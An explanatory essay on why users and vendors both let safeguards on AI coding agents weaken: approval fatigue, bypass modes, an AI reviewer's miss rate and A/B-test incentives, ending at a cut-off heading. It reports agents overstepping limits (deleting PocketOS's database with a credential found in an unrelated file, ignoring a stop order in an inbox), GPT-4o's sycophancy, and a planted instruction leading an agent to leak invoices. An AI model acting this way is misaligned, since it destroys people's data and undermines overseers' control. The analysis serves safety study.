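# Safeguards that both users and vendors would rather defeat

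## When do the user and the vendor both want a safeguard gone?

A safeguard is a feature or procedure meant to prevent harm by stopping, slowing, checking or recording an action, such as the guard on a factory press or the confirmation prompt before a computer deletes a file. Safeguards take time and cost money. They usually survive because either the customer they protect or the company that would have to pay for an accident wants them. But neither wants a safeguard that annoys customers, loses the company sales, and mostly prevents harm to people outside the transaction. Safeguards in AI products are often in this position, as some in cars and factories have been for decades.

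An early account of the general problem, Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical faults do. Moore and Anderson (2011) wrote that whoever has to defend a system often bears only part of the damage when it fails.

A developer tells an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as running commands or sending messages, to clean up a web server. Partway through, the agent asks for permission to delete a database that a few thousand students use. The developer has already approved dozens of harmless steps that evening. The developer wants to finish and the company that sells the agent wants a satisfied customer, so both have a reason to want the permission step gone. The students would want someone to read the request carefully, but they have no part in the decision.

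Something close to this happened to the engineer Alexey Grigorev in February 2026, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post on his blog (as alexeyondata). Grigorev was moving a website with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month, he put the new site on the same infrastructure as an online course platform, against the agent's advice. The file that recorded which servers already existed was still on his old computer, so the setup tool began building duplicates. During the clean-up, the agent said it would use the tool's own destroy command because that would be simpler. Grigorev thought this was reasonable and let it run. The command wiped out two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored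 it a day later. Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's own list of causes starts with his decision to let the agent run such commands at all, which "removed the last safety layer".

### The parties and the kinds of safeguard

An accident two months later involved more parties. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was part of the programming tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent hit a login problem while working in a test environment, found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, which hosted the data. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers who had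 come to pick up cars. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents. Railway later recovered the data.

In this accident, PocketOS was the user. A vendor is a company that sells or runs the product containing the safeguard, and here the vendors were Anthropic, Railway and the maker of Cursor. A third party is anyone else the product's use may harm, here the rental firms and the people waiting at their counters. The fourth party, the regulator, was not involved that day. It is a public body that sets rules for vendors or users and can punish those who break them.

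*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that AI agents blur the line between user and overseer, since the person who wants the task done must also judge whether each step is safe. The user therefore has a reason to hurry through safety checks that rely on their judgement.

Three kinds of safeguard matter most for agents. A confirmation is a prompt that makes the user approve an action before the agent carries it out. Deliberate friction slows an action down. (Friction is any time, effort or interruption that a safeguard imposes on the user, so confirmations cause some too.) Railway's dashboard had such a delay at the time of the accident. Anyone who deleted a storage volume there had 48 hours to undo it, as Abdelwahab explained on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent instead sent its command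 to Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Monitoring means watching or recording what a user or an agent does, so that somebody can detect harm and act on it. Defeating a safeguard means making it ineffective, whether by switching it off, tricking it or approving everything unread.

### Who wants which safeguard

Users and vendors do not dislike all safeguards equally, and their wishes can differ. Putting the two questions side by side gives four cases.

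| | The vendor wants it | The vendor does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| **The user wants it** | Card-fraud checks | Spending limits in games (some users) |
| **The user does not want it** | Copy protection | Vehicle emissions tests |

Card-fraud checks have support on both sides because both sides lose money to fraud. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, the banks that issue US debit cards bore 28.3 percent of fraud losses in 2023 and merchants bore 49.9 percent, leaving 21.8 percent for cardholders. The issuers' share was down from 59.8 percent in 2011, but fraud more than doubled over those years, from $7.80 to $17.60 per $10,000 spent. Issuers therefore lose about $5 per $10,000, roughly what they lost in 2011, and still have a reason to keep the checks. Merchants and cardholders bore nearly all of the increase.

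Copy protection in video games serves only the vendor, and some players detest it. According to heise online's *Games*, William Volckmann studied Denuvo, a widely used protection system, and found that a game whose protection is cracked earns on average 15 percent less over the first twelve weeks than comparable uncracked games. So little revenue remains after that point that Volckmann concluded publishers could then drop the protection at minimal loss, which means even the vendor wants it for only about three months.

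Spending limits in games are the reverse case because of the money involved. In *What Makes Players Pay?*, Amano and Simonov (2024) used complete records of 2.5 million players of one mobile puzzle game, which earned 96 percent of its in-game revenue from loot boxes, paid lotteries for virtual items. Just 1.5 percent of players provided 90 percent of revenue, so a limit that most players would never notice can remove much of the vendor's income. In the paper's simulations, spending caps kept nearly all of the help that loot boxes give players in the game and stopped the firm from profiting from overspenders.

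Germany's games-rating body can reward a game that has spending switched off by default with a lower age rating, which gives it a wider audience. According to Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026), the minutes of a meeting with the European age-rating organisation, only one game took up the offer in two years. The minutes give no reason, and some publishers may have found the change too much work. Still, the low uptake suggests that the reward is evidently worth less to publishers than the default would cost them.

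A car's owner wants to pass the emissions test, and the garage wants the owner to come back for repairs, so both prefer a lenient test. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that customers value this leniency as a service, even though it is illegal and harms everyone else. The security expert Bruce Schneier described the same situation for cheap internet-connected devices in *Testimony at the U.S. House of Representatives Joint Hearing* (2016), calling their insecurity "a form of invisible pollution". In October 2016, someone had taken over a huge number of webcams and video recorders and used them to knock Twitter, Reddit and PayPal offline for most of a day. Schneier observed that the owners of those webcams did not care because the webcams still worked, and the sellers did not care because they had moved on to newer models.

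The place of an agent's confirmation prompt in the table depends on whose data is at risk. A developer wants the prompt if the database is the only copy of their own work, but if it belongs to a few thousand students, the developer and the vendor may have as little reason to keep the prompt as drivers and carmakers have to keep an emissions test.

### The user who sets a limit and regrets it

The table also treats each user as having one settled wish, but a user's wishes can change. A gambler may set a deposit limit of 50 pounds on Monday morning and want it at 500 on Friday night. The vendor earns from deposits, so it has good reason to grant the Friday request, even though the same user wanted the safeguard on Monday.

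British rules protect the deposit limit a gambler has set from a later impulse to raise it. Under rule 12D, as set out in the Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards*, a customer's limit can rise only after a 24-hour cooling-off period, and only if the customer then confirms the request again. A reduction takes effect immediately. When limits overlap, the stricter one applies, so a customer with a daily limit of 10 pounds and a weekly limit of 100 can deposit at most 70 in a week.

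The type of limit also matters. A gross deposit limit caps total deposits regardless of withdrawals, whereas under a net limit each withdrawal lets the customer deposit more. Since 30 September 2026, the date set in the Gambling Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026), operators have had to offer gross limits at least as prominently as any other type. Some had stopped offering gross limits and had to reintroduce them.

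Friday's gambler can agree to a limit in advance, an opportunity the person waiting for a rental car never had. This makes users who change their minds an easier problem in principle than third parties, although the gambler also bears the consequences of a choice made at another moment. In practice, most software has no equivalent of the gambler's 24-hour wait. After losing his database, Grigorev stopped letting agents execute commands and turned on deletion protection in two places. He noted that anyone can still switch the protection off with an explicit command, so he could remove it himself if he became impatient.

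### The condition

Whether the user and the vendor together want a safeguard gone depends on a comparison of costs. Let *c* be the user's cost of friction and *m* the revenue the vendor loses because of the safeguard. Let *p* be the chance of a dangerous action and *d* the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that the safeguard stops, so its miss rate is 1 − *d*. Let *h* be the harm that one dangerous action does if nothing stops it. The user, the vendor and third parties each bear part of *h*, and *s* is the fraction that the user and vendor bear between them.

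The pair wants the safeguard gone when

*c* + *m* > *p* × *d* × *s* × *h*

and society as a whole loses by its removal when

*c* + *m* < *p* × *d* × *h*.

Adding the user's and the vendor's costs makes sense because the two deal with each other. A vendor can compensate an annoyed customer with a lower price, and a customer can pay extra for a product that interrupts less. Third parties have no part in that bargain. When both inequalities hold, the user and vendor gain by removing a safeguard that is worth more than it costs. If *s* is 1, the user and vendor bear all the harm, and the inequalities cannot both hold.

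This example uses invented figures for one developer's working day. The agent asks for confirmation 100 times, each prompt takes 10 seconds, and the developer's time is worth 60 dollars an hour. The vendor loses 2 dollars a day because some customers leave for a product with fewer prompts. The chance of a dangerous action is 1 in 2,000 per day, and the developer catches half of them. An uncaught one does 200,000 dollars of harm, of which the user and vendor bear 25,000.

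| Per day | Calculation | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| User's friction | 1,000 seconds at 60 dollars an hour | 16.67 |
| Vendor's lost revenue | | 2.00 |
| **Cost to the pair** | | **18.67** |
| Loss avoided, user and vendor | 1/2,000 × 0.5 × 25,000 | 6.25 |
| Loss avoided, third parties | 1/2,000 × 0.5 × 175,000 | 43.75 |
| **Total loss avoided** | | **50.00** |

Together, the user and vendor pay $18.67 a day to avoid $6.25 of their own expected loss. Dropping the prompts would leave them $12.42 a day better off, but everyone taken together would be $31.33 a day worse off.

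Even a perfect catch rate would save the user and vendor only 12.50 dollars, less than the 18.67 dollars the prompts cost them. With 25 prompts a day and the same catch rate, the cost drops to 6.17 dollars, and the prompts become barely worth keeping for the pair. They would also have reason to keep the original number of prompts if they bore more than about 37 percent of the harm. Schneier proposed shifting harm in this way for insecure webcams, by making manufacturers liable. His alternative was minimum security standards, which leave the pair's incentives alone but take the decision away from them. If the developer gets careless and the catch rate drops below about 19 percent while the prompts take as long as before, the safeguard costs more than all the harm it prevents, and society would be better off without it.

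The user's half of this reasoning goes back at least to Herley's *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), which concluded that people are right to ignore security advice. If an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim wastes 10 hours clearing up, advice against it breaks even only if following it takes each user less than 0.98 seconds a day. Herley also argued that if everyone spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, the time would be worth about a hundred times all the losses from that kind of fraud. Following such advice would therefore be a net loss for society as well as for the user, unlike in the agent's case. Herley's cases also differ in who bears the harm. Banks were covering nearly all of their customers' fraud losses, which gave them good reason to look for other defences, whereas nobody in the developer's bargain is exposed to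 the harm in that way.

### Where the arithmetic falls short

People act on the risk they perceive, and they perceive it badly. Grigorev put two and a half years of student records at risk to save 5 to 10 dollars a month, and it is hard to believe he would have done so had he known the true odds. Mitchell and colleagues list several habits that lead people to underestimate the risk of agents, including accepting an automated suggestion even when it is wrong and growing complacent about a system that usually works. If the developer in the example believes that *p* is 1 in 20,000, the pair's expected saving appears to be 63 cents, and the prompts look absurd. A vendor that hears about accidents across thousands of customers should have a much better estimate, but it has little reason to volunteer one that makes its product sound dangerous.

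Concern for its reputation gives a vendor a reason to keep a safeguard. Reputational damage is part of the vendor's share of *h*, but it is hard to estimate in advance. PocketOS's founder named Cursor, Anthropic and Railway in a post that spread widely. A week after the deletion, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface would now wait 48 hours, as they already did on the dashboard. The public accident had made the existing delay worth extending. But reputation matters only when people can trace the harm to a vendor, and the owners of the hijacked webcams could not even tell that their devices had taken part.

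Some harms can't be priced. Schneier thought it acceptable to let the market decide how secure software should be when a crash meant losing a spreadsheet, but not once a crash could kill someone. The formula treats a 1 in 2,000 chance of $200,000 in damage as equal to a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of $200 million, and few people who might suffer the damage would agree. A vendor would also disagree, but because a company can lose no more than it owns. Other people bear any harm beyond that, so the share that falls on the user and vendor shrinks as the possible accident grows.

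## Do people still check what an agent asks them to approve?

The worked example assumed its developer had a 50 percent catch rate. Below about 19 percent, the prompts would have cost more than the harm they prevented. The 50 percent assumption now looks optimistic, because when Anthropic showed a clearly dangerous command to 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 percent refused it.

People lose attention when they must approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Researchers and vendors call this approval fatigue. Most of the usage figures come from Claude Code, the agent Grigorev was using when he lost his course platform. Until August 2026, it asked by default before running a command or changing a file. New sessions on most plans now start with an automatic reviewer, a second AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The figures describe how people behaved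 before this change.

### Nearly every prompt gets a yes

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent. If the company counted the same way both times, the share they refused fell by more than half in five months.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that people approve without reading, because most prompts concern routine commands that an attentive user would approve too. Anthropic's argument that people click without reading relies on a comparison with plans, the outlines of intended work that the agent presents before it starts. Users reject 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of prompts. But people often reject a plan because they want the job done differently, and hardly anyone has a preference about how an agent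 lists the files in a folder. The gap therefore probably overstates the difference in attention.

The fall in refusals is harder to explain unless people are checking less. Over the same months, many users were writing rules that let routine commands run without a prompt, and the most impatient had stopped seeing prompts at all. The remaining requests should have been riskier on average, and the people answering them more careful, so refusals should have risen. Better models that propose fewer mistaken commands may account for part of the fall.

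Many users skip at least some confirmation prompts. In Claude Code, 25 percent of interactive sessions start in a bypass mode, a vendor-supplied setting that lets an agent act without any confirmation. About 62 percent of users have either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. That figure includes both people who once silenced a single prompt and people who never see any, so it is a better measure of how many users have found a way to skip prompts than of how many have stopped seeing them.

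By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule allowing shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Few of them had kept their rules narrow. Anthropic counted 5 percent who allowed any shell command and another 43 percent who allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive, since a Python program can also delete a folder.

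### One swapped prompt

Usage figures can't show how many dangerous requests people approve, because nobody knows how many there were. Anthropic therefore planted some in an experiment. Through a research firm, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it never ran anything harmful.

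Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a person had approved. People refused 6 that the reviewer would have allowed, and 110 got past both. People also refused less often as sessions went on, from about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

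Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product and published the result in the announcement of that change. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so a developer whose production database is at risk may well check more carefully. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while many real ones are harder to recognize. Both of these would tend to make the testers catch more dangerous commands than developers do in ordinary work.

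Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17 to 5 percent comes from comparing different people. Those who had got through 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the result for the human testers believable. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) called confirmation fatigue real but pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11 percent. He wanted more independent confirmation of a separate claim in the same announcement, that the reviewer protects against malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. The finding that testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands would also benefit from independent replication. But even if people guarding their own work caught twice that share, they would still miss nearly three dangerous commands in four.

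### People who know that threats are coming

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some of them are attacks. Across more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats, and 7 percent of players approved every prompt.

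Players approved 11.7 percent of the obviously destructive commands, such as an order to erase the whole disk, but 35 percent of those that accessed something outside the task, such as a file of stored cloud passwords. They also blocked many safe commands. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players refused one routine command, which clears out old build files, 45 percent of the time. A developer who refused safe commands that often at work would get very little out of an agent.

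Two small laboratory studies, neither run by a vendor of agents, found similar approval rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3 percent of the time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, half of them malicious. Those who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the next action, approved 55 percent of the malicious requests.

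| Experiment | Who decided | Unsafe share of requests | Unsafe requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers, unaware of what was under test | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers with a conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan | People without software backgrounds, asked about every action | 39% | 59.7% |
| scalex.dev | Game players, warned of threats | About 34% | About 66% |

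The experiments used different people and commands, so the table cannot isolate the effect of rarity. But the catch rate was by far the lowest in the one experiment where danger was rare and unannounced, as it is in ordinary work. The other three rates probably show the upper range of what people catch with current prompts.

### From approving to interrupting

Users who stop approving individual actions may still be supervising in some other way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found signs of this in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it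 stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that newcomers who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Other readings are possible, and Anthropic mentions some of them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. The product also started everyone on step-by-step approval by default, so part of the shift may be people changing a setting they never wanted. The sample includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the rest from the start.

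Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of these interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have done that. Interrupting shows that a person is engaged with the work, but not that they are thinking about whose data it touches.

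Users also have to interrupt an agent in time. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and it did not stop when she told it to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the fullest collection of such accidents, analyses 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, losing or leaking files. In the reports that showed when users noticed the harm, 83 percent noticed immediately, yet 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome ended in at least some permanent loss.

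Anthropic concluded that a legal duty to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its later tester study gives that view some support. But neither study shows that people who watch and interrupt an agent catch the dangers that people who click "approve" let through. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer prompts. It cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise this way, since developers can test the result before releasing it. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, the shift to this kind of supervision may be slower or look different.

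### Why the reading stops

The most obvious cause is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle agents' requests. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all much alike. A third of those who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think this is an underestimate. In the browser game, too, misses fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a session, though time running out could produce the same pattern.

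Repetition may not fully explain why people approve overreach, because in Yan's experiment a group that saw fewer prompts let more of it through. Participants in this group could set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts and let through about 60 percent of the overreach, while people who had to decide on every action saw 18 and let through about 40 percent. The group that set rules had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The two designs differed in more than the number of prompts, so the experiment can't show why this group did worse. It does suggest that people who ask to be consulted don't necessarily check what they are asked to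 approve.

Not reading approval prompts can also be a sensible choice. Herley argued that the daily effort security advice demands of everyone outweighs the harm it prevents, and this applies closely to confirmations. At the rates in the worked example, a developer would meet one dangerous prompt in 200,000, or about one every eight years. Even flawless reading would take more effort than it was worth to the user and vendor.

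Herley's extreme case was the warning browsers show when a website's security certificate is out of date or doesn't match. He found no evidence that it had ever saved a user from harm. Most criminals' sites didn't use certificates, so they never triggered the warning, while legitimate sites with mismanaged certificates triggered it regularly. Experts described the worst that could happen to someone who clicked through, but users had learned that usually nothing did. Herley also observed that people who write security rules ignore the effort the rules demand of users, so each new rule looks worthwhile by itself, but together they become impossible to follow. Approval prompts add up in the same way when an agent sends a hundred a day.

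His account explains why people keep rejecting plans, which habituation does not. A bad plan wastes the user's own time, so the user has a reason to read it. The account also fits what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues about how they divide their attention. More than three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said the same of requests they did not expect. This selective checking works as long as the dangerous requests are among those that look risky.

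People often don't, because the prompt shows a command but not its effects, which are where the danger lies. Approving "python3 setup.py" looks like routine installation, but it authorises whatever that script contains. In Zhong and colleagues' study of file damage, failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. Inattention wasn't the only cause. Users had let actions through automatically in 80 of the 105, and in 31 the prompt had not told them enough to judge (some reports had both problems). People post about accidents but rarely about bad commands they refused, so these numbers don't measure how often review succeeds.

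The game offers a cleaner comparison. Three of its threats were disguised as a familiar instruction to run one of the project's own scripts. Players missed these 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. The log just above the prompt showed the script's suspicious contents.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much unsafe approvals fall when the prompt includes more information. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Across all their scenarios, unsafe approvals fell from 55 percent with the conventional prompt to 43.3 percent when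 it showed the exact details of the action. They fell to 32.5 percent when the prompt showed a full log and the user's original instructions, and to 24.2 percent when it also stated the combined consequence in one place.

That last improvement may be chance, since each version had only 20 participants and the estimate ranged from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Most of the gain came from simply giving people the facts. Approval of harmless requests also fell slightly as participants got more information, from 91.7 to 85.8 percent. Even with the consequence stated just above the buttons, participants approved about a quarter of the requests they should have refused.

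Better information takes longer to read. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with the fullest version. Over 100 prompts a day, that is 27 minutes against 55, and people with deadlines don't have the extra time. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described having three hours to deliver something: "I'm not going to read anything." Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. In the survey, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused a plainly dangerous command, so some of the respondents who said they read carefully are probably less careful than they think.

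The last cause is that the person checking each step also wants the task done. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from the output they approve, but a developer working alone has no one else to do the checking.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared at the rare moment when they have to step in. Developers who supervise coding agents take some of the expected shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other evidence in the paper is weaker. One study it cites for reduced brain connectivity looked at people writing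 essays with a chatbot, which is a different task from approving shell commands. At present, there is better evidence that a day of approval prompts dulls attention than that a year of them erodes skill.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while following a plan already in motion. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's autonomy figures give the objection some weight, since experienced users do change how they supervise. But those figures count interruptions and don't show how many dangerous actions the interruptions stopped.

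Approvals from tired users could also shape the agents themselves. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues worry that if developers count an approval as evidence that the agent did well, training would favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These would weaken later checks further. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not demonstrate it in any product. Salerno and colleagues raise a similar but more immediate worry about permission systems that learn from a user's past decisions. Such a system would treat months of clicking "allow" under deadline pressure as a settled preference and stop asking for approval.

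## What does a vendor gain by letting a safeguard weaken?

A permission system that learns to stop prompting would suit the vendor as well as the tired user. People who are interrupted less get more out of the product, and the vendor can measure this within days. Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use the automatic reviewer ship about 25 percent more code changes. Part of that gap may exist only because the busiest developers switched first. Still, a product team can cite a figure like this in a meeting, but it has no comparable figure for the databases that prompts saved.

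### What a two-week test can measure

Software companies often try out a change with an A/B test, in which they randomly give some users one version of a product and the rest another, then compare what the two groups do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects the experience of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 such experiments a year, and some run over 100,000. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.

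Suppose a vendor tests its agent with and without a confirmation prompt (the figures are invented). Without the prompt, half the users come back in the second week. The prompt lowers that by 2 percent, to 49 in every 100. Without the prompt, one user in a million has a serious accident during the fortnight, and the prompt halves that risk. A common rule of thumb gives the number of users each group needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level:

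*n* ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference between the groups and σ² is the variance of the outcome the vendor measures. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *q*, σ² is *q*(1 − *q*), averaged over the two groups.

| Outcome | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| User returns in the second week | 50% | 49% | 40,000 |
| User has a serious accident | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 48,000,000 |

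A vendor that tests the prompt with 40,000 users in each group will probably notice that the prompt reduces use. In 94 percent of such tests, nobody in either group will have an accident. If one accident does happen, there is a one in three chance that it happens in the group with the prompt, which makes the prompt look harmful. With the same number of users, it would take about 46 years to detect that the prompt halves the risk. Yet if the product has 10 million users, the prompt prevents 130 serious accidents a year.

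The table understates the problem because it assumes that the vendor hears of every accident. A customer whose car reservation disappears belongs to neither test group, and the vendor may never record the loss. So a team that follows its test results will drop the prompt, even if nobody has decided that accidents don't matter. It can do the same with each later prompt and get a favourable result every time.

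A vendor could avoid the problem by measuring the catch rate instead of counting accidents, as Anthropic did when it planted dangerous commands in front of paid testers. By the same rule of thumb, about 310 testers per version would be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 13.6 percent to 6.8 percent. But somebody has to want and fund that experiment, whereas any A/B test produces usage figures.

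Longer tests sometimes help. In the two cases below, a company that stopped at two weeks would have misjudged its own interest. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that push down clickbait and ad-heavy pages. After a month, these users viewed about 0.4 percent more items, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks but had recovered by three months and then rose.

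Most participants in the workshop considered such reversals rare, and thought that published accounts exaggerate them because they make better stories. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Participants listed changes to content quality among the exceptions, and those are the closest examples to a safeguard in the collection. But the rarity of reversals is bad for safeguards that protect third parties, because a drop in use during the first two weeks is usually permanent. A longer test would then only confirm that the vendor does better without the safeguard.

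### Good test results against the testers' doubts

Workshop participants agreed that experiments are one of several inputs to a decision, along with judgement about drawbacks and benefits that the metrics don't measure. In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh test results against that kind of judgement.

OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the training added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree. So nobody had set out to remove a safeguard. Users in the small A/B test liked the new model, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the checks before launch measured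 sycophancy.

OpenAI sided with the users. It finished releasing the model on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, because it was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four of them said that users of the winning version of ChatGPT were more likely to come back every day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had doubts about that version. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees recalled that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, the company had identified the problem before the launch but hadn't measured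 it, although it could have, since Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI then went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered overly flattering. It kept that version to preserve the gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The harm in this case fell mainly on users, who had liked the flattery when they tried it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and we can't tell from the count how many crises the chatbot caused. Still, a test of user preference can miss crises like these.

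### A screen-time limit with a ceiling on its effect

Unlike OpenAI, TikTok measured whether its safeguard worked. In March 2023, it introduced a 60-minute daily screen-time limit for minors, which they could easily bypass or switch off. Internal documents about the limit became public in October 2024 because Kentucky's attorney general had redacted a lawsuit against the company so poorly that Kentucky Public Radio could copy the hidden text. A judge then sealed the complaint, but reporters had already read it.

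*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that in TikTok's own experiment, teenagers spent about 108.5 minutes a day on the app without the tool and 107 minutes with it, a fall of 1.4 percent. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The company judged the tool by three other measures, the top one being whether media coverage of it increased public trust in TikTok.

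The complaint also describes a limit on how well the safeguard could work. As the Associated Press reported in *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers cut their use by more than 10 percent, and an executive approved the feature only on condition that it hardly affected the company's "core metrics". A 10 percent cut would have been about 11 minutes and still left the average teenager on the app for more than an hour and a half a day. Kentucky alleges that when the feature cut use by a minute and a half, TikTok did not try to improve it.

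TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, and it pointed out that it had introduced the limit voluntarily. The state had reason to choose the most damaging passages. Planning to review a feature after an unexpectedly large effect is also ordinary caution, and "revisit" need not have meant "weaken". It is harder to explain why the company set an upper threshold for the effect but, as far as the complaint shows, no lower one.

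### When the dialog does the weakening

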